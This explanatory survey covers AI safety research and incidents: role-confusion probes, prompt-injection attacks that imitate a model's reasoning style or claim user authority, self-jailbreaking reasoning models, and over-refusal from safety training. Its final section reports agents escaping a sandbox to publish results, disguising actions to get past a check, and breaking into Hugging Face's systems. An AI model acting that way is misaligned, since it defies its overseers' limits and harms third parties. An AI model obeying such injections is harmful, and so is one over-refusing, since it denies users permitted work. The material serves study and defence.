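If the label determined the user score, the middle column would be close to zero. The score fell by 3 to 12 points in all four models, so the label has some effect. The paper's appendix describes labels as weak offsets to a dominant style, and the figures support that. The main text makes the stronger claim that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", which a probe can't establish, because a model might store the true label in another pattern that this probe doesn't read.

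The system role seems to depend on position instead of style. When the researchers placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into a text, it had a system score of about 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100%. They tested this only on gpt-oss-20b, but the effect would help explain why system messages have less influence as they get longer, which other researchers had observed.

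They also tested 160 of the conflicts that Geng and colleagues had written. They used the ratio of system score to user score, measured before the model wrote anything, to predict whether the user's instruction would override the system's. The ratio had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Role confusion therefore seems to explain some of the disobedience in *Control Illusion*, but much of it remains unexplained.

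### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

A reasoning model has to rely on its own chain of thought, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to re-derive every conclusion before acting on it. If the model identifies its own reasoning by style, a stranger should be able to get it to rely on their text in the same way by imitating that style. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models with a benchmark of 313 harmful requests.

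When the requests came alone or with standard jailbreaks, the models complied with 0% to 4% of them. When the user's message also contained a passage that imitated the model's reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed, o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models complied with more than 80%. The three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%.

The same imitation worked on agents. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. On its own, the command worked 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With imitated reasoning next to the command, the agent attempted the upload in 56% to 70% of the attacks.

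Two variations help explain why the imitation works. In one, the researchers gave absurd reasons for complying, such as the user having a lucky coin or wearing a green shirt. The absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. If the model had weighed the passage as a stranger's argument, the absurd reasons should have worked much less often.

In the other variation, they kept the argument and rewrote it in ordinary prose. Average success fell from 61% to 10%. A finer breakdown on gpt-oss-20b suggests that sentence structure matters most: turning clipped, note-like sentences into normal ones cut success from 61% to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%. (The main test puts the same model above 80%, so the drops are more informative than the starting level.)

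### Does the score predict which attacks succeed?

Ye and colleagues compared the probe's scores with whether each attempt succeeded. On gpt-oss-20b, the imitated passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Across all 626 attempts, half imitations and half rewritten, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

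That curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The rewritten passages presumably fill most of the low-scoring groups and the imitations most of the high-scoring ones, so the curve partly repeats the comparison between 61% and 10%. Charles Ye, who posts on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, acknowledges that the score does not predict success well among passages of the same style. He calls this experiment "more fuzzy" than the one on agents because rewriting a passage changes many things at once.

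The agent experiment is cleaner because only the framing varied. The researchers wrote one fixed command and 212 framings for it. Some framings explicitly attributed the text to the user or to a tool, some used the formatting of other chat systems, and some gave no hint of a role. The probe scored only the words of the command. Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Framings that attributed the text to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Merely stating who was speaking, which anyone can do, shifted the activations in the same direction as the real label.

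The user score predicted whether an attack succeeded even when the researchers used a regression to control for the role each framing declared. Each rise of 0.1 in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. So the effect isn't only due to framings that claim the user's authority being better attacks.

### Cause or correlation

Researchers usually test whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Ye, writing as charlescye, says his team tried this and some early results looked good, but they were not robust and the team did not test much further. He now regards the probe's direction as a downstream measurement of the model's role feature, not the vector that controls it.

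His causal argument uses instrumental variables, a method from economics. The researchers can't directly set the model's perception of a role, but they can shift it by varying the framing. If the framing affects success only through perceived role, then the link between user score and success must reflect a causal effect of role perception. Success can't have caused the score, because the probe measures the score before the model writes anything.

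Changing how a command is framed can change more than its apparent role. Copying the formatting of a chat message also makes the command stand out from the page around it, and presenting it as part of a tool's data may make it read like a quotation. Ye argues that any hidden factor would have to respond to both real role labels and claimed roles and also lead to compliance, and that any such factor is either role identity or a component of it. This reply is reasonable, but it broadens "role" to include something as loose as whether the text seems addressed to the model.

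*Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a steering vector meant to strengthen obedience to the system message. Adding it made the model comply more with whichever instruction it apparently already tended to follow, and even random vectors increased compliance. The vector was not a role probe's direction, so the result doesn't contradict Ye and colleagues. But future steering results need a comparison with random vectors before anyone interprets them as control over perceived authority.

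In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, an outside test published in October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internals. They used 2,000 attacks on each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and sorted the attacks by whether the model had followed the injected instruction. They then measured how well each method distinguished the attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs.

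| Method | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| PIShield, trained to spot injected text | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attention Tracker, which measures attention shifting away from the trusted instruction | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The figures are AUCs. The role probe detected successful attacks better than failed ones, as role confusion predicts, though the gap was small on Gemma. PIShield detected failed attacks better, perhaps because an injection that is easy to recognise is also easy to reject. Attention Tracker detected successful attacks better than the role probe did on both models, so perceived role may not be the internal signal most closely related to the failure.

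Gupta and Tembey say that their study is not a strict reproduction. They used the system score, whereas Ye and colleagues used the user and reasoning scores, and they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. Differences in wording or length between successful and failed attacks could also explain part of the pattern. The study offers modest independent support for the correlation but no new evidence about causation.

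### Recognising the speaker or recognising the attack

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing a hidden command to send a file of passwords to a stranger, and ignores the command. Ye and colleagues, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues, distinguish two ways this can happen. With role perception, the model identifies the command as part of a tool's output, which has no authority to give orders, however it is phrased. With attack memorisation, the model has seen many requests for password files in training and recognises another one. The agent behaves the same way in both cases until an attacker writes a request unlike any in the training data, which a model relying on memorisation would not recognise as an attack.

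They conclude that current models rely on memorisation, for two reasons. The models score almost perfectly on benchmarks, but attackers who adapt still succeed, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The probe results also suggest that these models lack accurate role perception.

Memorisation also causes problems when nobody is attacking. A model that has learned to discount passages resembling its own reasoning, but can't tell whose they are, has to discount its real reasoning too. Its chain of thought then becomes a poorer guide to what it will do, and so less useful for monitoring the model. Likewise, a model that treats every upload as suspicious will hesitate or refuse when its user wants a file uploaded. The model's judgement about what looks dangerous then overrides the user, who has the authority to decide.

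This may already be happening. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, but seem to do so by concluding that the passage doesn't sound like their own thinking. This is an impression from the models' outward behavior, since the researchers didn't have the access to activations that probing requires.

The same write-up describes role confusion that involves no attacker. Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command, and in later turns treats it as a real instruction from the user. An agent that does this can give itself permission for an action that needed a human's approval. Memorising known attacks does little to prevent this, because there is no attack to recognise.

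Perception and memorisation aren't the only ways to resist an injected command, however. An agent asked to summarise a page could also ignore a command to upload passwords because it has nothing to do with the summary, without accurately perceiving who is speaking or remembering similar attacks. Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee resistance. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which the agent had met an injection and a probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did nothing to protect against it. Better role perception might not have changed those outcomes, because the model had already noticed the danger when it failed.

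### Newer and larger models

The evidence for role confusion inside models comes mostly from four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The most detailed results come from gpt-oss-20b alone, which is a favourable case. Ye and colleagues note that all the models they tested clearly separate user text from their own answers, but fewer separate the reasoning role in a way a simple probe can detect, and gpt-oss-20b does so especially well. It was also the most susceptible to plain injections in the agent test.

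The behavioural evidence covers more models. Imitated reasoning succeeded on 74% to 92% of requests with three models from other developers: GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui told *MIT Technology Review* for its 2026 article *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* that they have since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the article gives no figures.

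All six models in the main attack experiments date from 2025. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, who likes the paper, says in the article that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now". He credits training and monitoring together, but doubts they will be enough for highly sensitive uses. Tramèr worked with Nasr and colleagues to break the twelve defences, so he has little reason to overstate how well defences work. The later write-up by Ye and colleagues cites a May 2026 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed against 11% of a set of automated attacks and GPT-5.4 failed against 25%. People who adapt their attacks would probably succeed more often.

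Ye's experiments can't show that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable, though he told the magazine there is "a real probability" that it is. They describe how certain models represent roles after a certain kind of training, and a model trained differently might give the label more weight. Falling attack success rates don't show that this has happened, because memorising more attacks would also lower them. The direct test is to repeat the three-label comparison on a model that resists these attacks and see whether text under a false label now scores according to that label. Only the developers of the leading closed models have the access needed to run this test on those models.

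## Does reasoning make a model safer, or can it argue itself out of refusing?

A reasoning model relies on its chain of thought, which is why the imitated reasoning in Ye and colleagues' attacks was so effective. A model's own reasoning can also lead to harm, without any attacker. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. The model noticed the problem, but then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although the request didn't mention security work. It went on to explain ways of manipulating people.

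A model self-jailbreaks when it reasons its way past its own safety training and helps with a harmful request, even though the user hasn't tried to jailbreak or deceive it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) introduced the term. Many researchers had hoped that reasoning would make models safer, because a model could use it to check a request against its rules.

### Excuses that no user offered

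Yong and Bach tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the ordinary chat models they were built from. Developers had trained the reasoning models on mathematics, science, puzzles or code, using fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning, or both.

Each model received the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests. GPT-5 scored the final answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (complete expert instructions), and any score above 1 counted as harmful. GPT-5 also read the chains of thought and marked every sentence that made an excuse for the request. Yong and Bach checked its marks against their own annotations of 250 chains. GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it reported an excuse, and it found 93% of the chains that contained one.

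The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, while their reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. Depending on the model, 20% to 60% of those harmful answers came after a chain of thought that contained at least one excuse for answering. Some excuses were that the user had a good motive or was only asking hypothetically. Others were that the answer could have benefits, was covered by an exception in the law, or was for education or fiction.

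The behaviour seems to be emergent. One of the model families, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases in them, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical". (A search for phrases could miss the same idea in other words.)

Yong and Bach conclude that reasoning training had not removed the models' ability to recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. When they asked the models directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time.

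Both figures are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5's instructions define self-jailbreaking as occurring when the model clearly understands the harm, so the cases it marked were likely to include that understanding. Since every request in the direct test was harmful, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The printed examples are more persuasive because the models in them call a request illegal and then help anyway.

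The attack success rates also depend on design choices. The 60% to 95% includes answers that scored 2, which are "mostly unhelpful" but contain one useful detail or some vague guidance. But in 102 cases of self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach annotated by hand, about 90% of the answers reached a score of 3, which means an accurate outline with some specific details. They also set the thinking budget at 500 tokens, much less than these models write on a hard problem. With a larger budget, a model might have ended up refusing, or produced more excuses for complying. All nine models have open weights, so the results are weak evidence about closed models whose developers combine reasoning training with safety training.

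### More compliance and less perceived harm

To find out what had changed in s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach examined its activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harm. To get the compliance direction, they gave the original model questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with a system message telling it either always to help or always to decline. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions. To get the perceived-harm direction, they asked the model to classify questions, using system messages that pushed it towards "safe" or "unsafe".

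The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still lean towards helping with it. To measure how strongly an activation *h* expresses one of these properties at a given layer, Yong and Bach computed

score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*V*‖

where *v* is the direction at that layer and ‖*V*‖ is the length of the directions from all layers joined together.

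The change in compliance was visible before the model began reasoning. At the last token of a harmful request, the original model had a strongly negative compliance score, while s1.1-7B had a strongly positive one. Training on science problems and puzzles had apparently left the model inclined to help with whatever it was asked.

After a sentence of reasoning that contained an excuse, perceived harm fell by 2.9 on average and compliance rose by 3.1. To check that the excuse was responsible, Yong and Bach kept the earlier reasoning the same and had the model rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer counted it as an excuse. The replacement sentences changed perceived harm by only 0.1 and compliance by only −0.2. Of the excuses, supposing a good motive lowered perceived harm the most, by 4.1, and speculating about the law lowered it the least, by 1.9.

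Yong and Bach then steered the model by adding the vector for perceived harm to its activations just after it made an excuse. The more strongly they added the vector, the more often the model refused. In their example, the user asked for a website promoting white supremacy, and the model had just supposed that the user might be writing a story. It refused when steered, but otherwise went on to give a step-by-step guide.

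The steering test is good evidence that perceived harm influences refusal in this model. It is weaker evidence that the excuses cause compliance, because a vector that makes a request look more harmful would probably produce refusals whatever had made the model comply. The test with rewritten sentences isolates the effect of the excuses better, but it measured activations, not refusals. So neither experiment shows how many harmful answers the model would have withheld without the excuses.

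Another result suggests that the excuses themselves can lead a model to comply. When Yong and Bach added sentences from s1.1-7B's chains of thought to the harmful requests, the original model complied, and so did models from another family. In that test, though, the excuse came from the user rather than the model's own reasoning.

### A repair with fifty examples

Yong and Bach repaired s1.1-7B by retraining it from the original chat model, this time with 50 safety examples mixed into the 1,000 reasoning examples. The safety examples came from the STAR-1 collection, in which each answer follows a chain of thought that applies AI companies' usage policies to the request. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives attack success rates before and after.

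| Model | Plain harmful requests | Adaptive attack | Request in the past tense | Attacker supplies the start of the answer | Collection of varied jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| s1.1-7B with safety examples | 4.9% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Llama reasoning model | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama reasoning model with safety examples | 8.1% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |

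The repaired s1.1-7B refused more than 95% of the plain requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science questions. That is a large effect for so little data. The safety training helped less against jailbreaks, and more examples of the same kind would probably not have changed that, since a Llama model trained on the full STAR-1 collection still complied with 21.4% of the varied jailbreaks. Yong and Bach suggest that the safety examples need to include jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

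The repair also did not stop the excuses. In about 37% of the cases where the repaired model gave a safe answer, its chain of thought still supposed that the user might have a good reason, but the model refused anyway. Yong and Bach found that its compliance score had fallen, and they believe this is why the excuses no longer led to harmful answers. An excuse alone is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer, and it seems to matter mainly in a model that already leans towards helping.

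### Thinking on and thinking off

Reasoning training changes a model's weights and also makes it write a chain of thought, so comparing models before and after the training can't separate their effects. Several studies cited by Yong and Bach found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even in models that do no separate reasoning. In Yong and Bach's own experiment, 40% to 80% of the harmful answers followed a chain of thought with no excuse in it.

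The Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can turn the models' thinking on or off without changing the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the share of unsafe answers in each mode for four model sizes.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
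| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every model size, although for the largest model the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0535). This agrees with earlier work in the survey by Hu and colleagues, in which forcing a reasoning model to think less made its answers less harmful. But the increases here are 2 to 9 percentage points, whereas reasoning training raised the rates in Yong and Bach's experiment by at least 55. The models and tests differ, so this comparison is only rough, but the gap suggests that most of the damage in Yong and Bach's models came from how training changed the weights, and a smaller part from the act of reasoning.

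A model can also look safe because it refuses too much, so a fair test has to include harmless requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b) on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. They sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal, and a request counted as refused, with or without thinking, if most of the 32 answers in that condition were refusals.

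Switching thinking on left the verdict unchanged for 70% to 97% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where verdicts changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three of the models complied more often with both types, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more often, possibly because OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason about its written safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment.

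The figures for Qwen3-8B show why rates from different studies are hard to compare. With thinking on, it gave unsafe answers to 20% of the requests in the first study, while its attack success rate in the second was 87%. Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests because these models do so well on the standard benchmarks that differences are hard to measure. In both studies, the comparison between thinking on and thinking off is more informative than either rate alone.

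### Has the model decided before it starts to reason?

If reasoning seldom changes whether a model refuses, the outcome may be set before the reasoning starts. Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the activation of the first token in the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. A second probe that received only that token's text did little better than guessing, so the information was in the model's internal state, not in the text. The researchers traced the signal back to the user's message, where it was weak through most of the message and rose sharply near the end.

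A good prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning has no influence. The probe's balanced accuracy, which gives refusals and compliance equal weight, was 76% to 88%, so it was wrong fairly often. Deciding early also isn't a fault when the request is obviously harmful and the decision is correct.

Ri and colleagues therefore tested the influence of the reasoning directly. They cut chains of thought short at various points, sampled eight final answers from each shortened version, and measured how much those answers disagreed. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight, the measure is

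4*q*(1 − *q*)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 for every model. A split of 95 to 5 gives about the same value.

They also looked for swings, where the text seemed to go from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance or the reverse. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained at least one. For each swing, they sampled 100 final answers from the reasoning up to that point and another 100 with the swing included. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers were already on the same side. The swings that did make a difference nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation about safety does occur in these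 models, but rarely.

This casts doubt on the idea that excuses cause self-jailbreaking. A model that writes "maybe the user is a researcher" may have already decided to help, and produced the excuse as a result. The high compliance score of s1.1-7B at the end of the request supports this, as do the excuses that the repaired model wrote before refusing. However, replacing an excuse with another sentence did change the model's internal measure of harm. Applying Ri and colleagues' method to s1.1-7B, with 100 answers sampled before an excuse and 100 after it, would show how often an excuse changes the outcome. The four models Ri and colleagues studied might also differ from s1.1-7B, whose developers trained it on reasoning with no safety examples.

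A model can reverse an early decision. In some models, the internal signal for refusal stays high for most of the reasoning and drops just before the answer.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Even if reasoning rarely changes a verdict, the reasoning text can itself be harmful. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, taken from collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and real conversations. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also served as judges, so they graded their own output as well as the others'. The judges scored the chain of thought and the final answer separately on twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation).

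For all 15 models, the reasoning scored worse on average than the answer, but the differences were tiny. The largest was for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 1.047 for its reasoning and 1.019 for its answers. Most prompts produced nothing harmful at either stage.

The rarer severe cases are more informative. Li and colleagues counted text as severe if it scored at least 4 on any principle. In what they call a leak, the reasoning is severe but the answer is not. When asked about poisoning someone's food, one model, GLM-Z1-9B, considered methods and ways to avoid detection, then refused. In an escape, the reasoning is acceptable but the answer is severe. When asked for recipes that might exist in a video game, the same model reasoned about the game's setting, then gave instructions for real weapons.

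Leaks occurred on fewer than 1% of prompts for 13 of the 15 models. The rate was 0.49% (about 200 prompts) for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.02% (about eight prompts) for gpt-oss-20b. The highest rate was 3.05%, for DeepMath-Zero-7B. Escapes were about as rare, with a maximum of 1.69%.

Li and colleagues emphasise that reasoning exposes risks that a check of the final answer would miss, and the leaks support this. But in six of the 15 models, including both Claude models and gpt-oss-20b, escapes were more common than leaks, so severe content was slightly more common in their answers than in their reasoning.

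The study has no condition with thinking switched off, so it can't show whether reasoning made the answers safer. In a leak, the reasoning may even have helped, since the model still refused in the end. Whether a leak does harm depends on who can read the chain of thought and whether other software acts on it.

### Some attacks get easier and others harder

The studies so far mostly used direct requests. Results are more mixed for attackers' prompts. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three similar non-reasoning models, using 35 sets of attack prompts. On average, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the reasoning models (42.5% compared with 45.5%), but the results for individual types of attack varied much more.

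| Type of attack | Sets of prompts | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 1 | 31% | 63% |
| Strange text added at the end of a request | 1 | 8% | 30% |
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 38% | 42% |
| Hidden control codes for a terminal | 2 | 49% | 53% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67% | 58% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84% | 66% |
| Requests for malicious web scripts | 4 | 33% | 4% |

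The overall average depends heavily on the 17 sets of role-play prompts. If each of the seven types counts equally, the order reverses and the reasoning models do slightly worse, at 45.1% compared with 44.4%. The average is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

Still, the table suggests that reasoning models do better when a request is openly malicious, as with malware, and worse when the attack is indirect. Krishna and colleagues suspect that a reasoning model tries to interpret everything in its input, including strange text that a simpler model would ignore.

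That explanation has to account for large differences between the model families. Automated-search attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 81.5% against its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. For the Llama pair, the rate was lower against the reasoning model, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%. The added text worked better against the reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen but never worked against the Llama reasoning model. The results for each of these two types of attack come from a single set of prompts, so another set might have given quite different figures.

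The pairs differ in more than reasoning. The Llama pair compares Meta's 70-billion-parameter model with a 49-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, and the Qwen pair compares a coding model with a general reasoning model. All six models date from late 2024 or early 2025. The study still shows that reasoning does not have the same effect on security for every model and attack. The Llama results suggest that a developer's other training choices can matter more than whether the model reasons.

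### What the training rewarded

Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking after fine-tuning alone, after reinforcement learning alone and after both, so no single training method explains it. The models were all trained on tasks that have solutions, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises, and a model does well on these by finding the solution. If no training task calls for refusing, the model never practises refusing.

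*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested a related failure, in which the request is harmless but the user is in danger. It combined ten algebra problems with 15 situations of increasing urgency to make 150 prompts. In the mildest situation, the user is in a noisy airport. In more serious ones, the user has taken too many tablets, or has a numb face and smells burning toast. In the most extreme, the user's parachute has failed. Each prompt then continues with "Anyway, can you help me with this assignment". A response counted as a refusal if it contained no final answer in the box that mathematical models normally use.

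As the urgency rose, Llama-3.1-8B addressed the danger instead of solving the problem, and its refusal rate approached 80%. Qwen3-32B almost never refused, and it solved more than 90% of the problems correctly even in the most extreme situations. Reasoning models took up to 15 seconds to reply. A system message that put the user's safety above everything else made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more often but had little effect on the strongest reasoning models.

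Lanzeray and colleagues suggest that the cause is reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer. A model that stops to help gets no reward on such a task, so training never reinforces stopping. They acknowledge that they found only a correlation, because they had no access to the models' training.

The evidence for a link with reasoning is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary lists GPT-5-nano among the models that ignored the emergencies, but the results section lists GPT-4.1-nano, which OpenAI does not class as a reasoning model. If that model behaved the same way, something other than reasoning must contribute. The measure is crude because it counts a response as no refusal if the model solves the problem, even after warning the user to call for help. Claude and Gemini models often responded this way, although the warning is what the user needed most.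 A model might sensibly take an algebra question from someone in free fall as a joke, so the situations with tablets or stroke symptoms are fairer tests.

### Safety examples that include reasoning

If training only on solvable problems causes the damage, adding cases where the right response is to decline should reduce it. The fifty examples in Yong and Bach's repair included such cases, and also gave the reasoning behind each decision.

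Training on refusals without such reasoning seems to teach a model to refuse too readily. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares its own method with one that trains a model on refusals that follow a fixed, uninformative piece of thinking. Qwen3-0.6B trained this way refused 83.6% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and its general reasoning got worse. Another method starts the chain of thought with a reminder to think about safety and leaves the rest to the model. This preserved more of the models' reasoning ability, but Qwen3-1.7B still gave harmful responses 46.6% of the time. The paper's own method, which trains a model on safety reasoning the model wrote itself, reduced that to 22.5%.

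Training on reasoned examples can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Ri and colleagues applied several of these methods to their four models. Training on STAR-1, the source of Yong and Bach's fifty examples, reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 45.5%. *ThinkSafe* gave a similar result, with rates of 30.9% and 44.6%. Yong and Bach's repair may have had a milder version of this side effect, which their safety benchmarks would not have detected because they contain only harmful requests.

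Training gpt-oss-20b on the same STAR-1 examples had the opposite effect. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests fell from 44.9% to 14.8%. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about safety, and the thousand STAR-1 examples, which were written for other models, may have overwritten part of that training.

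## What goes wrong when an agent must choose between instructions during a long task?

A model asked for stolen card details has to decide whether to help, but an agent that works for hours makes thousands of smaller decisions. Many are about scope, such as whether the task covers a particular file, server or public website. The agent's instructions also come from several places, because the person who sets the task usually points it to documents that contain more instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents got such decisions wrong, and Anthropic disclosed three more from its own tests. All five involved a fault in software or configuration, and in each one a model also did something without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

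### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them as a GitHub pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, although it was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then opened the pull request.

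All the authority in this case starts with OpenAI's staff, who set the task. When they asked for a speedrun, they implicitly delegated some of it to the benchmark's instructions, since the model could not do the task without following the benchmark's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec allows users to delegate authority implicitly. The benchmark's instructions were therefore not a prompt injection. They were not hostile, and the model was right to treat most of them as instructions.

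However, the staff had reserved the decision about where the results should go. Delegated authority doesn't cover decisions that the person delegating it has reserved. The benchmark's rule about GitHub would have applied if OpenAI had said nothing about publication, but OpenAI's "only to Slack" instruction took priority. Similarly, an architect's assistant who is told to prepare a competition entry and show it to nobody outside the firm should follow the competition's rules about drawings and scale, but not its rule about sending the entry to the jury.

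The model could have been unsure what the staff wanted. A speedrun result presumably needs a submission to count as a record, so perhaps they wanted one and had mentioned Slack only as the place to report back. That reading is strained, but a model that found it plausible should have asked. If it had asked on Slack, OpenAI could still have published the result the next day, whereas publishing first could not be undone. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark. To avoid this kind of outcome, the Model Spec says models should check with the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse.

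The sandbox blocked the connection, which was evidence that the system's owner did not want it made. That should have settled any remaining doubt, but the model spent an hour getting around the block.

OpenAI does not publish the model's reasoning from this run, so the cause is uncertain. The model may have forgotten the Slack instruction, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It may have remembered the instruction but ranked it below the benchmark's. Or it may have ranked the two correctly but prioritized finishing the task. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because a model can recognize that a sandbox is a restriction without remembering the Slack instruction.

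Another case in the same post points towards the last explanation. The model noticed that other systems had private solutions to its problem and tried to recover them. When an automated check blocked the attempt, it got past the check by disguising what it was doing. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it did this to avoid the check. In that case, at least, the model recognised the safeguard and treated it as an obstacle.

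The implementation fault in the speedrun incident was the weakness in the sandbox. If OpenAI had repaired only that, the result would have stayed inside, but the model would still have tried to publish it. Earlier models may have made the same misjudgement. OpenAI says that they found no vulnerability and gave up on the pull request, which suggests that they had also set out to make one. If so, the sandbox kept the misjudgement harmless until a more persistent model found the weakness. A sandbox would not help with an agent that has ordinary access to its user's GitHub account, because the agent could publish from there without escaping.

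OpenAI also lists some minor cases in which no document contradicted the user. In one, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began searching the user's other machines without a good reason. It also tried, unsuccessfully, to enter other employees' machines. In another, many of its processes had stalled, and it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. The machine's permissions would have allowed the command, but they were set without this task in mind and are little evidence of what the user wanted. In the Model Spec's example, an assistant makes the same mistake when it deletes every file on a desktop.

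### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

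The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving secret data, called a flag, from the target program. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of work to measure the models' full ability.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

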